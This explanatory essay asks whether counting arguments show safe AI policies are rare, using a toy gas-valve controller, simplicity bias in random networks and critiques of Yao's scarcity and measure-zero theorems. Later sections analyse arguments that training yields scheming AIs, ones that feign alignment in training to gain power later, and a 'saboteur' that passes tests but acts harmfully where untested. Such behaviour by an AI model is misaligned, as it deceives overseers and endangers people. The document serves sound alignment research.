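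This unit holds the valve shut on every reading exactly when none of its weights is positive. If one weight is positive, the reading with only that sensor on gives a positive sum, and the valve opens. If no weight is positive, no sum of them can be positive either. Each weight has a 1/2 chance of being negative, so with n sensors:

probability of "always hold" = 2^(-n)

For ten sensors, this is 1/1,024. For twenty, it is about one in a million, while the uniform count gives about 10^-315,653. The probability still shrinks as engineers add sensors, but only exponentially.

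With two sensors, we can work out the probability of every table, assuming that both weights come from the same distribution.

| Policy | Threshold unit | Uniform count |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Open if only the first sensor is on | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Open if only the second sensor is on | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Copy the first sensor | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Copy the second sensor | 1/8 | 1/16 |
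| Open if at least one sensor is on | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Each of the other ten tables | 0 | 1/16 |

In this table, the valve opens on exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3 readings with probability 1/4 each. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for any number of sensors n, the number of readings that open the valve is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n - 1.

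Their proof draws the sizes of the weights first and the signs second. For two sensors, suppose the first weight is larger in size than the second. The valve opens on three readings if both weights are positive, two if only the first is, one if only the second is, and none if neither is. In general, once the sizes are fixed, each of the 2^n ways to assign the signs makes the valve open on a different number of readings. The assignments are equally likely, so these numbers are too.

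A tolerance also has a different effect for this unit than under the uniform count. With ten sensors, a policy allowed to open the valve on at most 1 per cent of readings can have up to 10 unsafe rows. The unit meets this limit with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent, compared with 1.9 × 10^-285 under the uniform count. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the unit's probability is about 10 per cent. For this unit and this definition of safety, the safe fraction is roughly equal to the tolerance.

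Random threshold units are no safer on average than random tables, because both open the valve on about half of all readings. But a random table nearly always opens it on close to 512 readings, while the number for a random threshold unit is spread over the whole range. A random threshold unit is therefore far more likely than a random table to be almost perfectly safe, and more likely by the same factor to be almost always dangerous.

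These probabilities also depend on details that seem unrelated to safety. If the engineer codes "off" as -1 instead of 0, reversing every sensor reverses the sign of the sum, so if one reading opens the valve, the opposite reading holds it shut. The unit therefore opens the valve on exactly 512 of the 1,024 readings whatever its weights are, and the probability of "always hold" is zero.

Adding a bias term also changes the probability. When all the sensors are off, the sum is just the bias, so "always hold" also requires a bias that isn't positive. A very small random bias therefore halves the probability, to about 0.0005. But if the bias tends to be much larger than the weights, it determines the output on most readings. If both are drawn from bell curves and the bias has ten times the spread of the weights, the probability is about 0.35, and it approaches 1/2 as the spread of the bias grows.

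### Networks with hidden layers

A similar argument works for the small network with ten inputs, four hidden units and one output. Suppose its hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so their outputs are never negative. If the output unit's bias and its four incoming weights are all negative, the final sum is never positive and the valve stays shut. Five numbers drawn independently from distributions symmetric about zero are all negative with probability 1/32, so the probability of "always hold" is at least 0.031.

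Under the uniform count, this network's size implies only that the fraction is at least 2^-784, because the network has 2^784 possible settings. If the computer stores each parameter as one sign bit and 15 bits of magnitude, at least one in 32 of those settings holds the valve shut on every reading. Counting settings can therefore give a very different fraction from counting distinct policies, even for the same network.

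| Way of drawing a ten-sensor controller | Chance of "always hold" |
|---|---|
| Coin flip for each row | 5.6 × 10^-309 |
| Threshold unit without bias, "off" coded as 0 | 0.00098 |
| Threshold unit without bias, "off" coded as -1 | 0 |
| Threshold unit with a widely spread bias | 0.35 |
| Four hidden ReLU units | At least 0.031 |

The four-unit network is too small to produce most tables, which might explain the result. Mingard and colleagues also sampled a network with seven inputs and 64 hidden units, which they prove is enough to compute all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits. They drew its parameters at random 10^8 times and recorded which function each draw produced. They did the same for threshold units.

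If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10^8 draws would be below 10^-22. Mingard and colleagues discarded every function that appeared only once, and the probabilities of the rest still ranged over many orders of magnitude. The 64-unit network favoured simple functions more strongly than the threshold unit did.

The 64-unit network meets even the strong version of Yao's expressiveness condition, because it can produce every table on its inputs. But a network that can produce every table isn't necessarily equally likely to produce each one, so expressiveness alone cannot justify the scarcity theorem's uniform count.

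More layers usually strengthen the effect. Mingard and colleagues prove that adding ReLU layers to the bias-free unit keeps the probability of "always hold" at 2^(-n) or higher. They also prove that, under certain conditions, each layer added to an infinitely wide ReLU network lowers the average entropy of the function or leaves it unchanged. Entropy here is the binary entropy of the share of inputs that give the output 1, so it is low when the network gives nearly all inputs the same output. In very deep networks, the probabilities of "always hold" and "always open" each approach one half.

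Some designs behave differently. Mingard and colleagues discuss a 2019 result by Yang and Salman, in which networks with certain settings seemed to favour no function over any other. They attribute this to a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. They think it can occur with some smooth activation functions but probably not with ReLUs. In that regime, the uniform count may be a reasonable approximation, and a single safe policy would then be as rare as the scarcity theorem implies.

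Other researchers have found that batch normalisation, a common method of rescaling the signals inside a network, makes ReLU networks less likely to compute a constant function. All these results concern networks before training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) examines the effect of training, in experiments that typically train 10^4 to 10^6 networks and count the functions they end up computing.

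### When the safe policy is complicated

Sampling random weights cannot make every table more likely than counting tables equally does, because the probabilities of all the tables add up to 1. Under any probability distribution over the valve's tables, the average probability of a table is 2^-1024, and at most 1,024 tables can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. Parameter sampling makes "always hold" more likely because it is simple.

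The complexity of a function can be defined as the length of the shortest program that computes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can calculate this exactly in general, so researchers use approximations such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how much repetition a string of bits contains. According to Mingard and colleagues, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2018 that the probability of a function under random weights roughly obeys an upper bound:

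P(f) ≲ 2^(-(b·K(f) + a))

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Mingard and colleagues caution that the bound has a rigorous proof only for the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. The bound also doesn't explain why networks have a bias.

This upper bound limits the probability of complicated functions but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common. "Open if exactly one sensor is on" is easy to describe, but a threshold unit without a bias can't compute it. If both weights are positive, their sum is positive, so the valve also opens when both sensors are on. To be common, a policy has to be simple for the particular network, which may differ from being simple to a person.

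Mingard and colleagues prove that random threshold units tend to compute functions with short formulas. For ten sensors, their bound implies that at least about 1 per cent of random units compute a function that can be written with fewer than 100 logical connectives such as AND and OR. Under the uniform count, fewer than one function in 10^29 has a formula that short. Even among seven-sensor functions that open on exactly half the readings, the most probable in their samples were the seven that copy one sensor.

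How much this helps with safety depends on what a safe policy has to do. Suppose opening the valve is dangerous on 512 readings that follow no pattern. If safety only means keeping the valve shut on those readings, "always hold" is safe. The bias-free threshold unit is then safe with probability at least 1/1,024, compared with 7.5 × 10^-155 under the uniform count. This lower bound holds however long or irregular the list of dangerous readings is, because a policy that never opens the valve is safe on all of them.

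The situation reverses if the plant also requires the valve to open on the other 512 readings. Only one table is now acceptable, and it is as irregular as the list. A threshold unit with ten inputs can compute at most 2^100 functions, even with a bias, so an acceptable setting exists for only about one in 10^276 of the possible lists. For all other lists, the probability of sampling an acceptable setting is zero, while the uniform count still gives 5.6 × 10^-309.

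Simplicity bias therefore helps only when some safe policy is simple. Yao argues that real safety rules are long and arbitrary. If so, random weights would be very unlikely to produce a policy that follows them closely and does everything else well. But Yao's example in the scarcity theorem is the function that outputs 0 on every input. The uniform count is especially misleading for this function because it is among the simplest.

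A weighting can make a safe policy fairly likely even if nobody builds knowledge of safety into it. This happens with the valve that must never open. A symmetric distribution of network weights contains no information about toxic gas, and it gives "open if at least one sensor is on" the same probability as "always hold", but it still makes "always hold", the safe policy, fairly likely. A defender of counting arguments could reply that safe policies are rare under nearly every other weighting that lacks such knowledge, but the average of 2^-1024 supports this only for irregular policies.

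### Yao's measure-zero theorem

Yao also makes a claim about weights directly. According to the measure-zero theorem (Theorem 5.3 in the first version of the preprint, 5.1 in the second), the robustly safe weight settings of a ReLU network have measure zero. If that were true, random weights would almost never be robustly safe, and simplicity bias would make no difference.

The four-unit valve network is a counterexample. Whenever its five output parameters are negative, it keeps the valve shut for every possible input, including faulty signals between on and off. No disturbance of the input can open the valve, so the network is robustly safe by Yao's definition. These settings fill one thirty-second of the parameter space, so their volume is infinite.

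Yao's proof defines a network's safety margin as the shortest distance from any input to the decision boundary, where the network's output changes. A network counts as robustly safe if its margin is at least ε. A setting is a density point of the safe set if the share of safe settings in a ball around it approaches 100 per cent as the ball shrinks. The proof then uses Henri Lebesgue's density theorem, which implies that if the safe set had positive volume, almost all its members would be density points.

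To rule this out, Yao changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the margin. Yao claims that even if the margin starts above ε, some small step takes it below. Every ball around a safe setting, however small, would then contain an unsafe one.

This contradicts an earlier step in the proof, where Yao states that the margin is a continuous function of the weights. Suppose ε is 0.01, a network's margin is 0.03, and moving the weights by a distance r changes the margin by at most 2r. Every setting of the weights within 0.01 of the network's own then has a margin of at least 0.01 and is still safe. Those settings form a ball with positive volume. Because the margin is continuous, there is such a ball around any setting whose margin is strictly above ε.

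The final step would fail even if every ball did contain an unsafe setting, because density depends on the share of the ball that is safe. Suppose we remove from a square every point whose coordinates are both rational numbers. Every disc inside the square, however small, is then missing some points, but the missing points have zero total area, so almost all the remaining points are density points of what is left.

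The theorem is wrong about the interior of the safe region, but Yao's argument works at the edge, where the margin is exactly ε. If the margin has a non-zero slope at such a setting, about half of any small ball around the setting falls below the threshold. These settings therefore cannot be density points, so together they have measure zero.

The margin is also a poor measure of safety, because it measures how far inputs are from a change of output, not whether the output is harmful. A network that always opens the valve has no decision boundary, and neither does one that never opens it, so both count as equally safe by this measure.

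In the paper's abstract, Yao instead attributes measure zero to the world's context having infinitely many dimensions while a model has only finitely many. The proof never uses this idea. Finite models can fail to represent a complicated rule, but that could leave the safe set empty or leave a large region of overcautious policies, depending on what the rule requires.

Some definitions of safety do give the safe set measure zero. If a controller must release exactly 2.5 litres a second, and its output can be any real number, almost any change to its weights breaks the requirement. Allowing a small tolerance would normally give the safe set a positive volume, as it did for the controller with a dial and in Yao's own simulation.

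Two of Yao's later results depend on the measure-zero claim. The learning result needs the safe policies to have zero probability before training. In the second result, Yao argues that training paths, the routes a network's weights follow during training, will almost never meet the safe set. This would not follow even if the safe set had measure zero, because a set with no volume can still lie across a path, like a very thin wall that anyone crossing a room has to pass through. In the appendix, Yao rules out such walls by assuming that the safe set has at least two fewer dimensions than the space around it, or very nearly. That assumption is also false for the valve network.

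### Measuring the safe region

Drawing random weights and counting the results works for a seven-input network, but the behaviour of a large trained network is too unlikely to be drawn by chance. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, treat this as an estimation problem and use the expected KL divergence as the cost function instead of the training loss. The KL divergence compares the outputs of two networks directly, whereas networks with the same loss may behave quite differently.

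Scherlis and Belrose also connect the problem with minimum description length, a principle that measures complexity by the length of the shortest description. A higher probability means fewer bits, so the weighting also changes how many bits it takes to specify a safe policy. "Always hold" takes 1,024 bits under the uniform count, ten with the bias-free threshold unit, and at most five with the four-unit network. For a trained network, this kind of estimate could give a lower bound on the probability of safety if the whole region around the network is safe. It would miss any safe networks elsewhere.

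Spizzirri cites *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) alongside Yao's theorem as evidence that safe behaviour is confined to a small region. Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models on user questions that contained factual errors. At each step, a model could answer honestly or give a sycophantic answer that agreed with the user, and each choice had its own probability of earning a reward. Xu and colleagues varied the two probabilities over a 10 × 10 grid. They ran 50 steps for each combination, with the ten most recent results in the model's context, and averaged over ten random seeds.

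The models reliably settled on honesty when honesty earned a reward more than half the time and sycophancy earned one less than half the time. When both usually earned a reward, some runs got stuck on sycophancy. When both usually went unrewarded, the models tended to switch back and forth. The safe region covers a quarter of the square of possible reward probabilities, which is far from measure zero, though Xu and colleagues describe it as narrow.

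The points in that square also represent environments, not policies. Xu and colleagues changed only the rewards in the context, not the models' weights. A test of Yao's claim would change a safe model's weights by small random amounts and record how often its outputs became unsafe. The figure of one quarter also assumes that all combinations of rewards are equally likely. A developer who rewarded honest answers and withheld rewards for sycophantic ones would be in the safe quarter nearly all the time.

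## From a small fraction to a claim about difficulty

Suppose an analyst has fixed the class of policies, the definition of safety, the tolerance and the weighting, and the safe fraction is still 2^-1024. That fraction measures only how much information a designer needs. The effort needed to get that information can vary enormously, so the small fraction doesn't show that a safe controller is extremely hard to build. For the ten-sensor valve, an engineer might collect 1,024 bits in an afternoon, or might fail to collect them in the lifetime of the universe.

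### What a tiny fraction implies

If only one table is safe, a designer who draws tables uniformly at random would need about 1.8 × 10^308 draws on average to find it. Nobody builds controllers this way, but a related limit applies to every design method.

Suppose each of the 1,024 readings has exactly one safe output, the designers don't know which, and all 2^1024 patterns are equally likely. Any table they choose is safe with probability 2^-1024. If they receive k bits of information about the plant, those bits can take at most 2^k values, so their method can produce at most 2^k tables. The chance that it produces the safe one is at most 2^k × 2^-1024. With 1,000 bits of information, that is 2^-24, or about one in 17 million.

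A fraction of 2^(-B) therefore means that designers need about B bits of information about safety, whether from tests, examples, written rules or their own knowledge. Developers who select only for capability, in a class where capability and safety are unrelated, should expect an unsafe system. This is the strongest argument for taking a counting bound seriously, and it is correct if the designers start out knowing nothing about which policies are safe. If they already know that opening the valve is either always harmful or always harmless, they need only one more bit to learn which.

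How hard the bits are to collect depends on the feedback the designers get. If their only test is to submit a whole table and learn whether it is perfectly safe, they will need about 9 × 10^307 tests on average, because each failure excludes just one table. If the test also reports how many rows are unsafe, they can start with any table, change one row at a time, keep the changes that lower the number, and finish within 1,025 tests. Or an engineer could state the safe output for each reading, which would take under three hours at ten seconds per answer.

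The safe fraction is the same in all three cases, but it is a good measure of difficulty only in the pass-or-fail case, where a near miss looks the same as a complete failure.

### Learning one policy among 10^47

Answering row by row stops working when there are too many rows. A valve with 100 sensors has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible readings, so a learner has to extrapolate from a small sample of them. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough whenever the learner chooses from a finite class of policies that includes the correct one.

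Suppose the class has H policies. The learner sees m readings, drawn independently from those that occur in use, each with its correct output. It then picks any policy that agrees with all the examples. This could be a bad policy, one with an error rate above ε, that agrees with them by luck.

1. A bad policy agrees with one random example with probability below 1 - ε.
2. It agrees with all m examples with probability below (1 - ε)^m, which is at most e^(-εm).
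3. There are at most H bad policies, so the chance that any of them agrees with all the examples is at most H·e^(-εm).
4. This chance is at most δ if m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the 100-sensor valve should open exactly when certain sensors are on and certain others are off, for example "open if sensors 3 and 40 are on and sensor 71 is off". Such a rule is called a conjunction. Each sensor can be required to be on, required to be off or left out, so there are 3^100 conjunctions, or about 5 × 10^47. For 1 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm of 3^100 is about 109.9 and that of 20 is about 3.0, so 11,286 examples are enough.

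| Class the learner searches | Bits to pick out one policy | Examples that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| All tables for ten sensors | 1,024 | 71,278 |
| Conjunctions over 100 sensors | 158 | 11,286 |
| Settings of a network with 10^12 16-bit parameters | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| All functions of 100 sensors | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8.8 × 10^31 |

The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, so each doubling of the class adds about 69 examples at this error rate. A correct conjunction is only one of the 2^(2^100) functions of 100 sensors, but this does not affect how many examples a learner needs if it considers only conjunctions. If the correct policy could be any function, and all readings were equally common, even the best learner would need about 5 × 10^30 examples, because it could infer nothing from them about readings it had not seen.

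Finding the conjunction takes little computation. The learner starts with all 200 possible conditions, two for each sensor, so at first it never opens the valve. For each reading on which opening is correct, it deletes every condition the reading fails to meet. With 11,286 examples, this takes about 2.3 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

The learned rule also never opens the valve when it should stay shut. The method never deletes a condition that belongs to the correct rule, because every reading for which opening is correct meets all of those conditions. It may keep unnecessary conditions, though, so the learned rule may hold the valve shut when it should open.

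These guarantees hold only if the labels are correct and the correct rule is a conjunction. The 1 per cent error rate also assumes that future readings resemble the sample. Lowering the error rate to one in a billion raises the bound to about 1.1 × 10^11 examples. Under Yao's related theorem on rare disasters, a learner needs more than 1/p examples to prepare for a disaster with probability p. A learner needs about three million examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster at least once. The conjunction learner avoids this problem because it learns only from readings on which opening is correct. It can do so because "hold" is a safe default.

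Yao also proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes all of them and causes a catastrophe on an input outside the set. This is compatible with the learning bound, which limits how often the chosen policy errs but doesn't guarantee that it is correct on any particular input.

The table also shows a weakness of the bound. It asks for 10^15 examples for a trillion-parameter network, more than developers have in text, yet large networks do generalise. The bound treats all policies alike, and a more useful version gives each policy h a prior probability P(h). If we let each bad policy mislead the learner with probability at most δ·P(h), these probabilities still add up to at most δ, and the number of examples needed for h becomes:

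m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The policy "always hold" has probability 2^-1024 under the uniform count, so it needs 71,278 examples. The threshold unit produces this policy with probability 1/1,024, and under that distribution the policy needs only 993 examples.

### Yao's learning theorem

Yao is much more pessimistic about data. According to the preprint's learning theorem (5.8 in the first version, 5.7 in the second), the average risk of any learner with a finite dataset stays above a fixed positive level.

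The proof assumes that the safe policies together have a prior probability of zero and that every other policy has at least some minimum risk of catastrophe, ε_min. Let q be the probability that the learner places on safe policies after seeing the data. The learner's average risk is at least ε_min·(1 - q). Any distribution with finite KL divergence from the prior also gives the safe policies zero probability, so q is zero and the average risk is at least ε_min.

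The scarcity theorem gives the safe policies a prior probability of 2^(-N). A learner can overcome this with N bits of KL divergence from the prior, so the scarcity theorem supports only a weaker theorem, which assumes that the divergence is at most K bits. Let q be the probability that the learner places on safe policies. Considering only the split between safe and unsafe policies, the divergence is at least qN - 1 bits, so q is at most (K + 1)/N. With N = 1,024 and K = 100, q is at most 9.9 per cent, so the learner's average risk is at least 90 per cent of ε_min. By the time K reaches 1,024, the bound no longer restricts q. The weaker theorem is another form of the rule that finding something with prior probability 2^(-B) requires about B bits of information.

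The minimum risk ε_min can also be very small. If the 100-sensor valve's readings are all equally common, one unsafe row gives an error rate of about 8 × 10^-31. Even if safe policies had zero prior probability, Yao's theorem would therefore be consistent with a learner whose risk is that small. For a controller whose dial sets the probability of opening the valve, the risk can be arbitrarily close to zero, so it has no positive minimum.

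Ordinary training conflicts with another step in the proof because it ends with one particular setting of the weights. If the prior is spread continuously over all settings, any single setting has probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite whether or not the network is safe. PAC-Bayes then gives no guarantee about the network's error rate, but it does not rule out that training could produce that network.

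In the first version's review of earlier work, Yao describes safety as "a highly compressible concept and thus rare". But a compressible concept has a short description, so it is easy to learn under a prior that favours short descriptions. By the weighted bound, learning a policy with a prior probability of 2^-20 takes only 1,686 examples. In the second version, Yao argues instead that safety rules are incompressible, which is a better reason to expect difficulty and doesn't depend on counting policies.

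### Where the bits could come from

In Nayebi's agreement problem, N agents have to agree on M objectives to within a tolerance ε. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as M·N²·log(1/ε). For 100 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 1 per cent, this expression is about 66,000, and the lower bound is that figure times an unspecified constant. The bound becomes astronomically large if nearly every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

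Training data could supply far more than 66,000 bits. Developers train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens, and at 16.6 bits per token, 30 trillion tokens contain about 5 × 10^14 bits. That is about 30 times what a trillion 16-bit parameters can store. If this text already reveals most of what people value, later training may only need to get the model to use what it has learned.

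Suppose a language model was trained on the safety manuals of 1,000 plants, and one manual describes the correct policy for our valve. Picking out that manual takes ten bits, whereas writing out the valve's table takes 1,024.

A defender of the lower bound can correctly reply that the pointer is short only because earlier training has already ruled out nearly everything else. Somebody still had to supply the rest of the information, so the total has not changed. But that information is much easier to obtain from existing text than from an engineer, who would need about 160 million years to supply 5 × 10^14 bits by answering one yes/no question every ten seconds.

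The number of bits in the text overstates how much the text helps, because most of them have nothing to do with safety. A model can also learn what people value without acting on it. The pointer therefore has to both identify the right manual and make the model follow it, even in situations that nobody tests.

### Counting only the capable policies

Most policies in these counts are useless as well as unsafe. A random table controls the valve no better than flipping a coin would, so a company would not sell it. The share of policies that do the job and are also safe, out of all those that do the job, is more relevant.

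Suppose the valve's task fixes the output on 900 readings, and safety fixes it on the other 124. Then 2^124 policies, or about 2.1 × 10^37, are capable. Exactly one of these is safe, so the safe share is 2^-124, or about 4.7 × 10^-38. This is 2^900 times the share of safe and capable policies among all tables, because the task fixes 900 of the 1,024 bits.

Exactly one capable policy makes the harmful choice on all 124 readings, so its share is also 2^-124. Perfectly safe and thoroughly dangerous policies are therefore equally rare. More than 99.9 per cent of capable policies make between 40 and 84 harmful choices.

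Dangerous policies outnumber the safe one by about 2 × 10^37 to 1 if one harmful choice is enough to make a policy dangerous, but the ratio is 1 to 1 if "dangerous" means consistently harmful. A small safe fraction therefore does not imply that any particular kind of unsafe policy is common.

Counting only capable policies can raise or lower the safe fraction. When the task and safety require different outputs on the same reading, no capable policy is safe. But in the corridor with an inspection point, every policy that completes the inspection also avoids the hazard, so the safe fraction is 1.

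Testing narrows the class further. Suppose tests cover 60 of the valve's 124 safety readings and training eliminates every policy that fails any of them. That leaves 2^64 policies. One is safe everywhere, and another is a perfect saboteur, which passes every test and makes the harmful choice on all 64 untested readings. Each makes up about 5.4 × 10^-20 of the total. The rest are erratic and make about 32 harmful choices on average. Counting policies this way gives good reason to expect errors on untested readings, but no reason to expect a saboteur.

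### Counting arguments for scheming

There is a well-known argument in AI alignment for expecting something like the saboteur. A scheming AI is one that pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power later. In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith argues that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

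Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope attack this argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by constructing a parallel argument for a plainly false conclusion. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that fail on new data.

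Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 10^8 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all the training problems right. They report that the share of these functions that also gets more than half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute. The relative-entropy bound puts this share below 10^-184,000,000, yet networks trained on the problem do generalise.

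Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for poor performance on a separate set of examples. This produced weight settings with nearly perfect accuracy on the training data and accuracy close to chance on new data. These settings were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds, which in the illustrated case reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

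This is strong evidence against any argument that counts functions and gives each the same probability. Belrose and Pope go further and reject the principle of indifference in general, citing Bertrand's paradox among other problems. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously scheme at about 0.1 per cent or less. The addition example doesn't justify such a low number, because refuting a bad argument for scheming leaves the question open until there is evidence about what training favours.

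Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a looser version of his argument more convincing. This version is only that there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it. They reply that the same could be said of networks that memorise their training data, and that decades of intuition about those networks turned out wrong.

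Many defenders deny that they were counting functions. In the discussion under the AI Optimists essay, participants credit Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, with a corrected version of the argument that counts the ways of implementing each function. Simple functions have more implementations, so this version correctly implies that networks generalise.

Simple functions have more implementations, as an example with 100-bit strings shows. If a function needs only the first 20 bits, the other 80 can have any values, so 2^80 strings implement it. A function that needs 40 bits has 2^60 implementations, so the simpler function is about a million times as common. Counting implementations therefore favors simple functions, much as choosing network weights at random does.

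One participant uses this to restate the case for scheming. A program that pursues whatever goal is in a certain part of its memory has a short description. Specifying one particular goal, such as helpfulness, takes extra bits. If it takes 30, programs with other goals outnumber the helpful ones by about a billion to one. This version doesn't predict that networks will memorise, so the addition example doesn't refute it.

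Whether schemers outnumber helpful programs depends on how much else a schemer needs. A schemer has to plan far ahead, recognise when it is in training and keep track of both the truth and its pretence. If this takes 40 bits more than helping honestly does, the schemers' 30-bit advantage becomes a 10-bit disadvantage, and helpful programs are about a thousand times as common. The participants give no measurement of either number, and they disagree largely about which is bigger.

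The defender answers that anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes a system that can plan and deceive, and that such a system needs little extra machinery to pretend. This restricts the count to capable policies, which makes the argument stronger than a count of all networks would. But the defender also concedes that pretending takes more computation while the system runs, which would favour honesty if training penalises slow methods. It is unclear how large this effect would be.

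Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate slot for its goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and people later describe some of these as a goal. If so, it makes little sense to count the possible contents of a goal slot. They argue that training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, which makes a separate slot unlikely. This is evidence about current methods, and it would matter less if training rewarded systems for pursuing many different goals over long periods.

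Experiments can test smaller versions of these claims. Participants in the discussion cite a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although a vast number of other wrong policies would still have fitted the data. This supports the view that a few well-chosen examples can exclude a very large number of bad policies. But the agent was not capable of scheming, so the result provides little evidence about systems that can recognise a test.

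### Search and the shape of the landscape

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments with creationist arguments against evolution. A creationist counts the possible sequences of a protein, estimates that perhaps one in 10^77 or one in 10^150 works, and concludes that a working one could never have evolved. This wrongly assumes that evolution draws whole proteins at random. Natural selection keeps small improvements, and working proteins often resemble other working proteins. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so evolution could make one by modifying the other.

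The valve example shows the same effect. Changing one row at a time soon produces a safe table that random draws would almost never find. As Gyges argues, the size of the space matters much less than whether small improvements lead to a useful result.

Gyges also draws on the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen 900 rows of the valve's table and has to guess the other 124. If every way of completing the table is equally likely, any method of guessing gets 62 right on average. Real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems, so methods that exploit their regularities do much better.

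The comparison is a good argument against the claim that rare systems are unreachable, but it is weaker as reassurance about safety, because selection improves only what the score measures. If the valve's score covered only the 900 task readings, changing one row at a time would get those right and leave the 124 safety readings unchanged. Gyges expects training data to help here, because most of it comes from people and contains a lot about human concerns. That is plausible for ordinary behaviour, but a schemer would also learn from human text.

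Gyges attributes the counting argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, as evidence, quotes its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on the 2^1,000,000 possibilities in a space of minds a million bits wide. Those passages rely on the size of the space. Other defenders claim that misaligned goals get most of the probability under every reasonable way of assigning it. The comparison with creationism doesn't refute that claim, but the claim still needs evidence about the probabilities that training produces.

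### Safety by construction

Designers can also change the class so that every policy in it is safe. Yao lists this as one possible way forward, describing systems whose structure makes them "safe by construction".

Suppose engineers install an interlock that forces the safe output on the valve's 124 safety readings. Without the interlock, 2^900 of the 2^1024 possible tables are safe on those readings, so the safe fraction is 2^-124. With it, the controller can carry out only those 2^900 safe tables, so the safe fraction rises to 1 even though the number of safe tables hasn't changed.

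The engineers still have to supply the 124 bits, but they do it once, in the design, and no later training or programming can undo it. They also have to know which readings are dangerous, and the interlock has to work. This is routine for a valve, but describing the unsafe outputs well enough to block them is much harder for a system that writes text or computer programs.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and must decide whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

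The proof uses programs that first run some other computation and open the safe only if it finishes. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A complete rulebook would therefore have to prove, for every computation that runs forever, that it never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible. One such program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Approving this program would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved.

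Pérez-Acle also shows that any sound rulebook of n bits misses a safe program of about n bits. The program contains a copy of the rulebook, searches it for evidence that the program itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook cannot contain such evidence, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe.

None of this depends on safe programs being rare. Infinitely many programs are safe and infinitely many are unsafe, so neither group has a definite share until somebody chooses a weighting. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from specially designed programs and was not typical.

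A gatekeeper also doesn't have to approve every safe program. It could accept only programs written in a restricted language with no instruction for opening the safe. Every program it accepts is then safe, and checking one takes no longer than reading it. It would reject the Goldbach program, which may well be safe, but that doesn't matter to a plant that needs a valve controller. In Pérez-Acle's positive result, the gatekeeper likewise needs a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must reject.

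A time limit removes the theoretical obstacle, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. Similarly, a computer could in principle check every row of the table for the valve with 100 sensors, because the table is finite, but at a billion rows a second this would take about 40 trillion years. To check a conjunction, the computer only has to read its conditions, and there are at most 100 of them.
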